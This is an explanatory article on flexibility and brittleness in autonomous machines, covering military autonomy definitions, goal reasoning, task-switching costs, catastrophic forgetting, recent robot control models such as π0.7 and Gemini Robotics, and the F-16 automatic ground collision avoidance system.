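# Flexibility and Brittleness in Autonomous Systems

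## What flexibility and brittleness mean in an autonomous machine

An autonomous system is a machine that works towards a goal without a person directing each step, such as a self-driving car, an uncrewed aircraft, a household robot or a software agent. Flexibility is its ability to change what it is doing, its role among people and other machines, or how it works out a problem. Brittleness is a sudden, steep fall in performance once conditions leave the range its designers had in mind. A delivery robot that finds another route when a lift breaks down is flexible in that respect, but the same robot could also be brittle if it copes with ten thousand dry pavements and then drives into the first flooded one.

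Factory engineers, roboticists, machine-learning researchers and military planners each developed their own vocabulary for flexibility and brittleness. The United States Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), which sets out how the service's future autonomous systems should behave, divides flexibility into task, role and method. These three categories are a usable starting point, but they need some revision.

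### Automatic, automated, autonomous

A garage door opener is automatic. A signal starts the motor, a switch or a count of turns stops it, and the opener responds to nothing else. An aircraft autopilot is automated. The pilot sets a course, a speed and an altitude, and the system keeps correcting for whatever pushes the aircraft off them. Both examples come from Zacharias and colleagues. In the first volume of the same series, the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), Mica Endsley wrote that traditional automation runs with little or no help from an operator but can do only the specific things its designers built it to do.

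Experts disagree about where autonomy begins. Endsley treated it as a matter of degree, with more sensors and more complex software covering a wider range of conditions and functions. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, quoted a 2012 definition from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board defined autonomy as a capability that lets a particular action of a system run automatically or, within set boundaries, govern itself. The board's briefing slides list the idea that autonomous machines think and act independently as a common misperception, because a machine's programmed capability limits what it can do.

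In 2013 the Air Force Research Laboratory adopted a nearly opposite definition, under which an autonomous system can respond to situations that its designers neither programmed for nor anticipated. The two definitions differ on the point that matters for brittleness, which is whether a machine can handle situations outside its programmed limits. A machine that never leaves those limits can have any degree of autonomy under the Board's definition, but it has not yet shown any under the laboratory's.

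Zacharias and colleagues offered a working idea rather than settling the matter, modelled on how a manager deals with a competent subordinate. People should be able to tell the machine what to do, what not to do and perhaps some of the reasons why, but should not have to tell it how. For example, an uncrewed aircraft might be ordered to watch a road until dusk, without crossing the border, so that a convoy can be warned of an ambush. The machine would choose the route, the altitude and the camera. It would also decide how to respond if a sensor fails or an enemy starts jamming the radio, because the working idea explicitly leaves unplanned conditions to the machine. If cloud hides the road, a machine that has been given the purpose can look for the ambush some other way, but one told only to watch the road has no basis for choosing a substitute.

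### Why the Board advised against levels

For years, people usually described such machines by their level of autonomy, from full manual control to full autonomy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Department of Defense-funded studies of these levels and judged them unhelpful to designers and even counter-productive. The task force's co-chairs gave three reasons. Levels draw attention to the computer instead of its collaboration with the operator, which is what matters. They wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps. They also suggest that an engineer can build a class of vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission.

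An ordinary drone flight shows why that last assumption fails. The aircraft may take off and follow its waypoints unaided, hand control of the camera to a person over the target, and fly itself home if the radio link drops, so no single number can describe its autonomy throughout the flight. The Board proposed that designers instead write down which cognitive functions belong to the person and which to the computer, accept that the split will vary with the phase of the mission and the person's rank, and make the resulting trade-offs visible.

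Later work followed the advice only in part. The U.S. Air Force volume of 2015 still described functions running at varying levels of autonomy, from fully manual to no human intervention, although it allowed control to pass back and forth during a mission. Zacharias and colleagues agreed with the Board and said they did not intend their own scheme to grade machines. Yet their book calls for a path of increasing levels of flexibility, from a machine with one task, one relationship and one hard-coded way of working to a machine that simulates its options over everything it knows. This brings back levels, but on three scales, one for each behaviour. Separate scales are still an improvement, because a machine that is versatile in one respect and rigid in another does not have to be given a single grade.

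### The three principles of flexibility

Task flexibility is the ability to change tasks or goals as the mission and the situation require. The concept is modeled on people, who seldom do any one job as well as it could be done but are good enough at many. They reorder, drop and take on tasks as circumstances change. Zacharias and colleagues give the military examples of an aircraft switching from reconnaissance to jamming, or from supporting ground troops to search and rescue.

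Peer flexibility is a machine's ability to switch between acting as a subordinate, an equal and a supervisor. The machine should help negotiate changes to its role, which requires some understanding of what the new role involves. The usual example is the F-16 fighter's ground-collision avoidance system, which takes control from a pilot who does not respond to its warnings and later gives it back.

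Cognitive flexibility is the ability to change how a task gets done, both immediately, when the situation changes, and over the long run, through learning. A cognitively flexible machine has several techniques and chooses among them based on the situation, its past experience with each, and whether a good answer now is preferable to the best answer later. Two examples are Watson, the IBM question-answering system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go.

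None of the three stands alone in this account. They rest on proficiency, which has four parts:

- situated agency, meaning a closed loop of sensing, assessing, deciding and acting in a real environment;
- adaptive cognition, meaning several modes of reasoning, from simple rules up to planning;
- multiagent emergence, meaning group behaviour that arises when machines interact;
- experiential learning, meaning improvement through experience.

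All three kinds of flexibility require situated agency and learning. Peer flexibility also requires the ability to communicate within a group, and cognitive flexibility also requires adaptive cognition.

Flexibility also depends on trust, which requires reasoning that people can follow, awareness of the situation and of the machine's own health, well-designed interfaces, and joint training. Proficiency enables a machine to change its task, role or method, and trust leads the people around it to permit the change. For example, a commander who has never trained with a drone will not let it change its own task, even if it could do so well.

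The part about permission is more informative than the part about adaptive cognition. Adaptive cognition already means using several modes of thinking flexibly on unexpected problems, so saying that cognitive flexibility depends on it is partly true by definition and adds little. The whole structure is a set of design requirements with a diagram. No experiment varied proficiency or trust and measured the effect on flexibility.

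### The edge of the envelope

Every machine has an operating envelope, the range of conditions within which it performs acceptably. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, the systems engineer David Woods attributes this envelope to finite resources and varying environments, which constrain every design. The envelope's edge is a zone rather than a line. It can be sharp or blurred, fixed or moving, and the people in charge may have modelled it well or badly.

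Suppose an engineer plots the performance of a camera-guided car against the intensity of rain. The curve stays nearly flat through drizzle and ordinary showers because the designers allowed for them. Robustness is this steady performance under the kinds of disturbance that somebody planned for. The envelope ends at the intensity where performance drops below what passengers would accept. Beyond that point, the car degrades gracefully if its performance declines gradually, because it slows and makes a few more errors. It is brittle if its performance drops suddenly, because it loses the lane altogether. Two cars with the same envelope can therefore behave very differently outside it. A robust car can also be brittle, since it may handle every kind of rain its makers thought of and still fail in the first dust storm.

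One way a machine can leave its envelope is through novelty, which Woods calls model surprise, where an event contradicts the assumptions behind the design rather than being a rare case of something expected. Another is saturation, where demands use up the system's capacity to respond and leave none for the next event. Woods also holds that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. His evidence comes from human organisations, including emergency departments and the Columbia space shuttle programme, so applying it to robots is an analogy, though a natural one. He contrasts brittleness with graceful extensibility, a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises occur.

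In the Air Force account, brittleness comes from relying on one method at each stage of processing, traditionally the best one the designers knew. Zacharias and colleagues point out that nobody can anticipate every operating scenario, so the best technique for the conditions a machine was designed for may be a poor one outside them, especially when an adversary is trying to push the machine out of those conditions. They propose cognitive flexibility as the remedy. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) made the more modest request that people or other machines be able to tell, after deployment, whether a system is still within its "envelope of competence".

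Robustness and flexibility have a tidier relation in machine learning, where both can sit on one scale. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, ranks systems by generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike those already encountered:

- No generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game meets nothing uncertain, so it has nothing to generalise to.
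- Local generalisation, or robustness. The system handles new examples from a known distribution within a well-defined set of tasks, as when a classifier trained on many pictures of cats and dogs sorts pictures it has not seen.
- Broad generalisation, or flexibility. The system handles a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. Examples would be a car that drives itself anywhere, or a robot that enters a strange kitchen and makes coffee.
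- Extreme generalisation. The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything before.

In 2019, before the language-model agents of the 2020s, Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached the flexible grade. The structure of the scale has held up better than that judgment. It requires a flexible system to handle situations its developers did not foresee. The Air Force principles do not quite require this, since an aircraft that switches from reconnaissance to jamming can do so because someone installed a jammer and wrote the software for it.

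### Eleven machines and a table

In an appendix to the Air Force book, written as a set of frequently asked questions, the Air Force Research Laboratory applies the three principles to eleven familiar systems and finds none of them clearly autonomous. Nine of the cases are more interesting than the other two.

| System | Flexibility credited | Ground for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Garage door opener | none | one trigger starts it, another stops it |
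| Autopilot | none | its task, its relation to the pilot and its way of controlling the aircraft never change |
| Adaptive cruise control | none | slowing or braking alters only how it does its one task |
| Air-to-air missile | none | a complex task, but a fixed one, done in a preprogrammed way |
| Roomba robot vacuum | none | it only vacuums, always as a subordinate, though newer versions map the room |
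| Ground-collision avoidance | peer | it takes control from the pilot and gives it back |
| Google's self-driving car | peer | some cars take control from the driver |
| Watson | cognitive | it adjusts its model to give better answers |
| AlphaGo | none | it uses knowledge to play the game, which makes it an AI but still an automated system |

The two remaining systems, automatic target recognition and the voice assistant Siri, are also rated as having no flexibility. None of the eleven systems is credited with task flexibility. Most of these ratings are easy to accept, but those for AlphaGo and the Google car are not.

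The main text presents both AlphaGo and Watson as models of cognitive flexibility. The appendix marks only one system as cognitively flexible, and the accompanying prose identifies it as Watson. Under a rule in the appendix, the main text takes precedence when the two conflict, so AlphaGo officially counts as cognitively flexible. The rule doesn't establish whether that classification is correct.

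AlphaGo satisfies the learning half of the definition during training, but it is doubtful that it satisfies the other half, switching between methods, during play. Training reshaped its neural networks before it ever faced a champion. In play, it combines those specialised networks with tree search (looking ahead through possible moves) in the same way on every move, and using two methods together is not switching between them. Much the same doubt applies to Watson, whose hundreds of question-answering components also work as an ensemble. It is hard to see a principled reason to give one of these programs the mark and not the other.

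The table's treatment of the Google car is worse. Zacharias and colleagues say the car can change its task from driving to making an emergency stop for a pedestrian. This closely matches the wording of the definition of task flexibility, but the table lists the car only under peer flexibility. The evidence for that comes from other manufacturers' cars: a Tesla that locks out a driver who keeps taking their hands off the wheel, and a Volkswagen that takes control and brakes to avoid a head-on collision. The precedence rule can't resolve the problem here, because the main text doesn't mention the Google car when it discusses flexibility.

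The appendix's treatment of adaptive cruise control shows the problem. That system also brakes without asking the driver, but the appendix treats the braking as a preprogrammed variation in how the system does its single task, and so not as any kind of flexibility. Slowing down for something in front of the car therefore counts as a change of task in the Google car, a change of role in the Volkswagen, and neither in adaptive cruise control.

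### How finely to divide a task

The inconsistency arises because any branch in a program, any "if this, do that", can count as a change of task. A thermostat switches between heating the room and letting it cool, and a Roomba switches between cleaning and finding its charger. If tasks are divided finely enough, every machine is flexible, and if they are divided coarsely enough, none is. Even the aircraft that turns from reconnaissance to jamming has only one task if that task is supporting the mission. Cognitive flexibility has the same problem, since any branch can also count as a change of method. Until someone settles how to divide a machine's activity, whether it counts as flexible depends more on who describes it than on the machine itself.

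*The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems* (Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke, 2022) defines flexibility as the ability to adapt easily from being good at one task to being good at a related one, and to cope with a diversity of tasks. In the paper, a task has four parts: a goal, any extra conditions, an environment and a measure of performance. In basketball, for example, the goal is to throw the ball into the basket. The full task might be to do so from the corner of the court, in a side wind, where a shot counts only if it goes in without touching the rim. A player needs fresh training when any of these details changes.

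The step that matters comes next. Before measuring anything, the investigator specifies a task context, which consists of a set of tasks together with the probabilities with which the system will meet them. Flexibility is then always flexibility relative to that context. One measure, adaptability, is

adaptability = −E[c(S, H, T)]

where c is the cost for system S to become able to do a new task T after a history H of earlier tasks, and E is the average over tasks drawn from the context. The cost covers both the search for a suitable configuration and the effort of switching to it. If the system can never do the task, the cost is infinite. The minus sign simply makes cheaper adaptation count as more flexibility.

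Their formalism also shows how misleading the results can be when work is divided into tasks carelessly. Another of their measures, task richness, counts how many tasks a system completes on a fixed budget. An imaginary vacuum cleaner that has slightly more than 100 units of energy, uses 10 per room, and needs no adjustment between rooms completes 10 tasks if each room counts as one. If each half-room counts as a task, at 5 units each, the vacuum cleaner completes 20 tasks on the same floor, so its richness doubles without any change to the machine.

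Mayer and colleagues partly address this with a second measure that weights each new task by its distance from the previous one, so a series of near-identical half-rooms adds almost nothing. But the measure requires a distance between tasks, and they concede that defining one rigorously in advance is hardly possible. Expert judgement can be used instead, but it isn't guaranteed to be correct.

They also resolve part of the disagreement about the braking car. A system can stay robust by adapting, so flexibility at a lower level can produce robustness at a higher one. If the task is to carry a passenger across town safely, the emergency stop shows robustness, because it helps the car keep doing that task despite a disturbance. If following the lane and stopping for obstacles are separate tasks, the same stop shows flexibility, because the car switches between them. Both descriptions are sound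 as long as the level is stated.

Even with a fixed context, whoever defines it could fill it with tasks for which the engineers had already written a branch. Chollet offers a sharper test by separating generalisation to situations the system has not encountered from developer-aware generalisation, where neither the system nor its developer has encountered them. If a programmer foresaw an event and wrote a branch for it, handling that event does not count as developer-aware generalisation. He faults benchmarks that contain many tasks for the same reason. Developers know the tasks beforehand and can prepare for each, so a good score shows that the system has a collection of skills but does not measure its flexibility.

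Together, these two accounts give a criterion that would settle cases like the Google car. Before looking at how the program is built, the examiner writes down the tasks, each with its goal, conditions, environment and pass mark. Some of the tasks must be new to both the machine and its developers. The examiner also counts the time and other resources each change takes, including any hours an engineer spends reprogramming the machine. If one of the listed tasks is "carry passengers through these streets", a car that brakes for a pedestrian is doing that task robustly and gets no extra credit for flexibility. The car would show flexibility in the demanding sense if it followed a police officer's hand signals across a field around an accident, when nobody had built or trained it for anything of the sort.

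This still requires some judgement. Every pedestrian is new in some detail, so a determined advocate could call each one an unforeseen situation. On Chollet's scale, handling new examples from a known distribution counts as robustness, but someone has to define the limits of that distribution before the test, not after seeing the score.

The criterion also distinguishes switching between prepared tasks from handling situations the designers did not prepare for, which the Air Force principles treat as one ability. The aircraft that switches easily from reconnaissance to jamming is usefully flexible, but it may still fail the first time it meets a situation of the second kind.

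## How a machine changes its task

An aircraft equipped for both reconnaissance and jamming needs something to trigger the switch between them, often an order over the radio. If the aircraft is to switch by itself, its software has to detect that the old task no longer fits the situation, choose a new one and carry it out.

Engineers have two main ways to build a machine that can change its task. They can store its goals as explicit data and have a program add, rank and delete them as events unfold. Or they can train one neural network on many tasks and use an instruction to select among them.

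### Reasoning about goals

When something blocks its plan, an ordinary planning program looks for another plan that reaches the same goal. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes an agent that can also replace the goal. The agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), is designed for simulated worlds with hidden information, hostile opponents and events outside its control.

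The method, now usually called goal reasoning, runs a loop while the machine carries out its current plan. Take a drone surveying a stretch of coast:

1. The software compares expectation with observation. A plan comes with predictions of what the sensors should report after each action. This one predicts open water, but the camera picks up a flashing light.
2. It searches for an explanation, meaning a cause that would account for the mismatch. The light could come from a boat in distress, a fishing buoy or the sun on a wave.
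3. It forms a goal to suit the explanation. A boat in distress calls for finding the boat and relaying its position, while a buoy calls for nothing.
4. It ranks the new goal against the existing ones and decides which to pursue now. The planner then works out how.

The software filters out most irrelevant surprises at the explanation step. A drone surveying a coast for a week will encounter many things its plan did not predict, such as a freshly painted harbour wall, and most of them have no bearing on the survey. Without an explanation, the software can detect only that a prediction failed, which is a poor basis for choosing what to do next.

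*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) starts from the premise that an intelligent agent must adapt when its goals need revision. It compares a goal-reasoning agent, which can change its goals, with two simpler agents, one that planned once at the start and one that replanned towards its original goal. The goal-reasoning agent did better than both. Success in these scenarios depended on responding to things the agent could not observe directly, which the method was designed to do. The result therefore shows that changing goals can help, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

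Goal reasoning also depends on knowledge that people supply. The explanation step can only propose causes that are in the agent's model, and the goal step needs a rule linking a cause to a worthwhile goal. A drone whose model doesn't include distress flares will explain a flare as something else or fail to explain it. Molineaux and Aha later worked on agents that learn models of events their designers left out. Until an agent can learn such models, it mostly chooses among tasks that people have prepared, although it can choose one at a moment nobody planned for.

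A machine can change its task without having explicit goals. A planner can simulate many possible futures, including what an opponent might do, and choose the action that gives the best results across them. In later work, a planner of this kind controlled a simulated navy ship that protected cargo vessels, and the ship patrolled even though nobody had programmed it to. The drawback is that there is no stored goal an operator can look up to find out why the ship turned.

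### When a switch pays

Ranking goals comes down to comparing what each is worth. Suppose the survey drone expects 20 units of value from continuing, and will lose that value if it diverts. A possible distress signal is worth 50 if it is real and nothing if it is not. Switching costs 3 in fuel and time. If p is the probability that the signal is real, the drone should divert when

50p − 3 > 20, that is, when p > 0.46.

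The threshold falls as the flight goes on. Once the drone has completed half the survey, it has only 10 units left to lose, so p need only exceed 13/50, or 0.26. A threshold fixed at take-off would make the drone too reluctant to divert near the end.

Noise is a more awkward problem. Suppose the drone re-estimates p every few seconds and gets 0.44, 0.48, 0.45, 0.49, 0.43 and 0.47 while nothing on the water has changed. If it diverts whenever the estimate is above 0.46 and resumes the survey whenever it is below, it changes task five times. It loses 3 units with each change, or 15 in total, which is three quarters of what the survey was worth, and it has finished neither job. The six readings average 0.46, the point where both tasks are worth the same, so the drone had nothing to gain by switching.

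The usual cure is to require the new task to win by a margin. With an extra margin of 5, the drone diverts only when

50p − 3 > 20 + 5, that is, when p > 0.56.

None of the six readings reaches 0.56, so the drone carries on with its survey.

The margin has to favour whichever task the drone is currently doing. If 0.56 replaced 0.46 as the cut-off in both directions, the drone would switch back and forth around 0.56 instead. Once it has diverted, it should return to the survey only if the survey's value, minus the same switching cost, exceeds the value of staying diverted by the same margin, which means 20 − 3 > 50p + 5, or p < 0.24. Between 0.24 and 0.56, the drone continues its current task. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a household thermostat uses it to stop the boiler repeatedly switching on and off.

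Hysteresis can keep the drone on the less valuable task. If the estimate is steady and trustworthy at 0.50, diverting is worth 22 and the survey 20, so the drone with the margin loses 2 units by continuing the survey. The loss can approach 5 just below the new threshold. A margin of 27 or more would keep the drone on its survey even if the distress signal were certain. Averaging several readings before deciding can also reduce dithering, but it takes time, and a boat in distress may sink before the drone decides. All of this assumes that 50 and 20, the values the designers chose before the flight, are sensible.

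### Changing the words

In robotics, a policy is the rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. An instruction-conditioned policy also takes a description of the task as input. Most general-purpose robot models of 2026 are policies of this kind, called vision-language-action models. They are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement.

Developers train them largely by imitation. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the standard objective, which is to adjust the network's weights θ so as to maximise

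E[log π_θ(a | o, C)]

Here a is a short run of upcoming actions, o is the recent camera images and joint positions, C is the context, and E averages over the training recordings. In most earlier models, C was only a sentence such as "clean up the kitchen". The network learns to assign high probability to the recorded actions, given o and the sentence. After training, a different sentence in the same scene produces a different movement, without reprogramming.

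Unlike ARTUE, the network has no list or ranking of goals. A person or another program has to decide on the change of task and supply the sentence, and the policy then carries out the change.

The sentence can also have no effect. If every recording of a fridge and a microwave shows food going from the fridge to the microwave, the picture alone predicts the action, so the network need not learn to use the words. Ai and colleagues tested for this with reversed instructions, telling the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge and, in another test, to put the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin. Their previous models did poorly. The new one did far better, though for the fridge task it also needed a generated picture of the intended result.

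### Interference and forgetting

Training one network on many tasks creates a second difficulty. A simplified robot with one adjustable weight, w, which sets how far its wrist turns, illustrates the problem. Opening a jar needs a turn of +1 and closing it needs −1, and the error is the squared distance from the correct turn.

If the robot trains on both jobs at once without being told which is which, the two tasks interfere with each other. The best compromise is w = 0, where the wrist doesn't move and the error is 1 on each job. If the robot trains on opening first and closing afterwards, w ends at −1. Closing is then perfect, but the error on opening has risen from 0 to 4. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, because learning the new task has overwritten the old one.

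Suppose the robot now receives a label c, which is +1 for opening and −1 for closing, and turns its wrist by w × c. It can then do both tasks perfectly with a single weight, w = 1, and more practice at closing doesn't make it worse at opening.

Real networks have billions of weights, but the same conflict arises in them. If the network takes a small training step of size η on task B, the error on task A changes by roughly

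ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

where each ∇L lists how quickly that task's error rises as each weight increases. When the two lists broadly agree, the product is positive and practising B also improves A. When they conflict, practising B makes A worse.

To preserve performance on old tasks, developers commonly mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to the weights that old tasks depend on most, or freeze the main network and train a small add-on for each task. Mixing requires keeping the old data, penalties limit new learning, and separate add-ons cannot improve one another. Better labels, like c in the toy robot, address the conflict directly and are the main idea behind π0.7.

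### π0.7 and its long prompts

In April 2026, the American start-up Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a robot-control model with about 5 billion parameters. Most of them are in Gemma 3, a Google model that interprets images and text, and 860 million are in an "action expert" that generates the robot's movements. The action expert produces 50 steps of movement at a time, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before starting on a new set.

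The main new feature is the prompt. Besides the overall task, it can contain the current sub-step ("pick up the peeler"), the desired speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, a flag for mistakes, the type of motor control, and images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate model generates these images. During training, the developers randomly left out parts of the prompt so that the model would still work when a user supplies only some of them.

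The quality score, which works like the toy robot's label, lets the developers train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to be clumsy. When the robot is working, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. To test this, Ai and colleagues sorted their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained eight models, with and without the labels, on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the data. Adding poorer data could make the model worse without labels, but with them it kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell.

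The developers recorded laundry folding mostly on light two-armed robots and never on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. When they asked the model to fold shirts with the UR5e arms, it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had folded with the smaller robot but never with this one, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. On average, the operators completed slightly more of the task than the model, 90.9% against 85.6%.

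The comparison is fair for a first attempt, but it doesn't show that the model would match operators who had practised on the new arms. The model's success rate is also not always 80%. According to Ai and colleagues, it is often above 90% on tasks in the training data and falls to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

The wording of an instruction can greatly affect how well a robot does a task. In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's account of its own work, a robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and did part of the job, but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the job step by step, with commands such as "open the air fryer". Success on this task reportedly rose from 5% to 95% with better instructions, but the company's account gives neither number, so the result is best treated as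 an anecdote about one appliance.

In coaching, a person breaks the job into steps, and the machine only has to carry out each one. Ai and colleagues then replaced the person with a higher-level model, trained on the coaching instructions, that issues the steps itself. Across five tasks, this model roughly matched live coaching, and training it required no new recordings of robot movement. The coaching still counts under the criterion of human effort per change, but talking a robot through a task several times takes much less effort than recording hundreds of demonstrations.

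### Recombination or recall

Physical Intelligence presents these results as early signs of compositional generalisation, meaning that the model combines skills from different tasks to do something new. A sceptical reading is that the training data was so extensive that it probably already included something close to the test. The website Live in the Future estimates that π0.7 learned from about a millionth as much data as language models were trained on before they showed comparable abilities. Either physical tasks have more transferable structure than text does, or the model is interpolating between similar tasks and the claims are narrower than they look.

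After a long search of their own data for air fryers, the developers found two episodes in which a robot pushed an air-fryer basket shut or set one down on a counter, along with some recordings from a public dataset made with a different arm. None looks much like loading a sweet potato. But Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot say for certain which tasks the model had seen, because a relevant movement may be in the data under another label or as an incidental part of another task.

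They also removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks, retrained the model, and compared it with a model that had lost a random 20%. Removing the varied data reduced performance on new short tasks far more. Recombination would predict this result because a model with fewer skills has fewer to combine, but recall would predict it too, because the most varied fifth of the data is also the most likely to contain an accidental near-match. Removing only the closest matches to one test task and retraining would better distinguish the two explanations.

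Shirt folding is better evidence than the air fryer. Human operators of the small robot usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e arms, the model gripped vertically, which suits their shape. It could not have copied this from laundry recordings on those arms, because there were none. It might have learned the vertical grip from other jobs on the same arms, but in that case it combined a grip from one job with a fold from another, which is recombination in the ordinary sense.

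Ai and colleagues accept that the model may be "remixing" its training data, but argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation. That answer is good enough for someone who wants a sweet potato cooked, but less so for someone trying to predict failures. A model that recombines movements freely should cope with any appliance that needs only familiar movements, while one that relies on close matches to its training recordings will perform worse the more an appliance differs from those recorded. The evidence so far supports the claim that the model can recombine known movements in a new order or on a new body, but does not show it producing a movement unlike any in its training.

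### A demonstration in place of an instruction

Some tasks, such as seating two Lego bricks, are easier to show than to describe. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, presents a robot model that can take its task from a demonstration. A person performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and an operator places the recording in the model's 30-second memory. The robot then attempts the task immediately, with no change to the network's weights.

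With a demonstration in memory, the robot succeeded 59% of the time across ten simple, short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The developers also briefly retrained the robot on about 50 demonstrations, five minutes of data for each task. Ten training steps raised success to 83%, while earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of steps. The robot can also use two demonstrations together. Given one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money from it, the robot did both in sequence and supplied the movements in between.

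Generalist AI reports that skills taken from a single demonstration still work after some changes to the scene, but are more brittle than skills acquired through retraining. So using a single demonstration, the quickest way to change the task, is also the least dependable. It avoids catastrophic forgetting because the network's weights stay fixed, which leaves earlier skills intact. The new skill presumably lasts only as long as the recording of the demonstration stays in memory.

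Brief retraining seems a reasonable compromise. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and the company found that robots improvised more when it retrained them less. After a single step of training on putting a block into a bowl, one robot moved aside a sheet of paper that was covering the bowl, though none of the demonstrations showed this. The developers think this is probably because a lightly retrained model stays close to its original state and keeps more of what it could already do. This fits what is known about forgetting, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would measure performance on the old tasks before and after the robot learned the new one.

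The recall problem applies here too. To find the nearest training examples, Generalist AI searched the descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes. This search will miss a similar movement labeled with a different name, a possibility that Ai and colleagues could not rule out in their own data.

### A planner that gives the instructions

Google DeepMind's robots use a planner to direct the policy that controls their movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the July 2026 version. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes a person's request, watches the room, breaks the job into steps and passes them to the policy, a vision-language-action model. It tracks progress and tries again if a step fails. A smaller version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed body within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

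This brings back part of the goal-reasoning loop, since the planner compares what should have happened with what did. In Parada's description, though, a person still sets the overall goal. The comparison is also imperfect. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at finding the moment when a key event occurs in a video. The model was less accurate at judging how far a task had progressed. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, it chose the correct one of five bands, from just begun to nearly complete, 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A planner that misjudges progress may repeat a finished step or move on from an unfinished one.

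Even a perfect planner is limited by how well the policy carries out each movement, which varies a great deal. Innovation Post also lists DeepMind's success rates for the movements themselves. With a five-fingered hand, the humanoid robot Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. With simpler two-fingered grippers on a different robot, rates ranged from 74% for general picking and placing to almost 90% for precise insertion.

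The next version arrived on 10 November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, says Google DeepMind evaluated it on more than 200 tasks and found success rates 30% to 100% higher than before. Those gains are relative, so a 100% gain would raise a 36% success rate to 72%. Apollo robots running the new model assembled car parts at several Mercedes-Benz factories with 96% success. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult. It matters because a robot that fails once in 25 attempts will fail often on a production line.

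Parada told Ars Technica that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. Interference would produce such a trade-off, but π0.7 is a partial counterexample. A single version matched models that Physical Intelligence had specialised for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it was faster than they were at building boxes and folding some of the laundry. It matched them partly because it was trained on recordings they had produced, so the company had to build the specialised models first.

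## How a machine changes its role among people and other machines

Some machines have to change who is in charge as well as which instructions they follow. Collision-avoidance software may overrule a pilot for a few seconds, and a software agent may stop work and pass a decision to its user. The machine must be able to act in either role, and the person or machine it works with must know about the change and be ready for it.

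### Taking control of an F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's brain until they pass out, and a conscious pilot can become disoriented or fixate on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory helped develop software to prevent them, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes how it works:

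1. The software predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain.
2. If the path leads into the ground, the software prompts the pilot to pull away.
3. If the pilot does nothing, the software takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb at 5 G, five times the force of gravity.
4. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the software returns control to the pilot.

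Shapiro describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 G and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright and climbed. The instructor, watching from another cockpit, could not tell whether the student or the software had recovered the jet until seeing the recording.

The timing of step 3 took the most care. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which is no use to an unconscious pilot, and their false alarms made conscious pilots trust them less. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* how engineers chose the moment. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The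 engineers could then work out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer find a takeover annoying and the last moment when a full-strength pull-up would still clear the ground.

If pilots normally recover at least 2 seconds before that last moment, software that waits until 1.5 seconds before it will rarely interrupt a pilot who is awake, and will still leave 1.5 seconds to allow for errors in its map or position. Earlier efforts used height above the ground instead of time, but a jet flying level and low over a plain may be in less danger than one diving from ten times the height.

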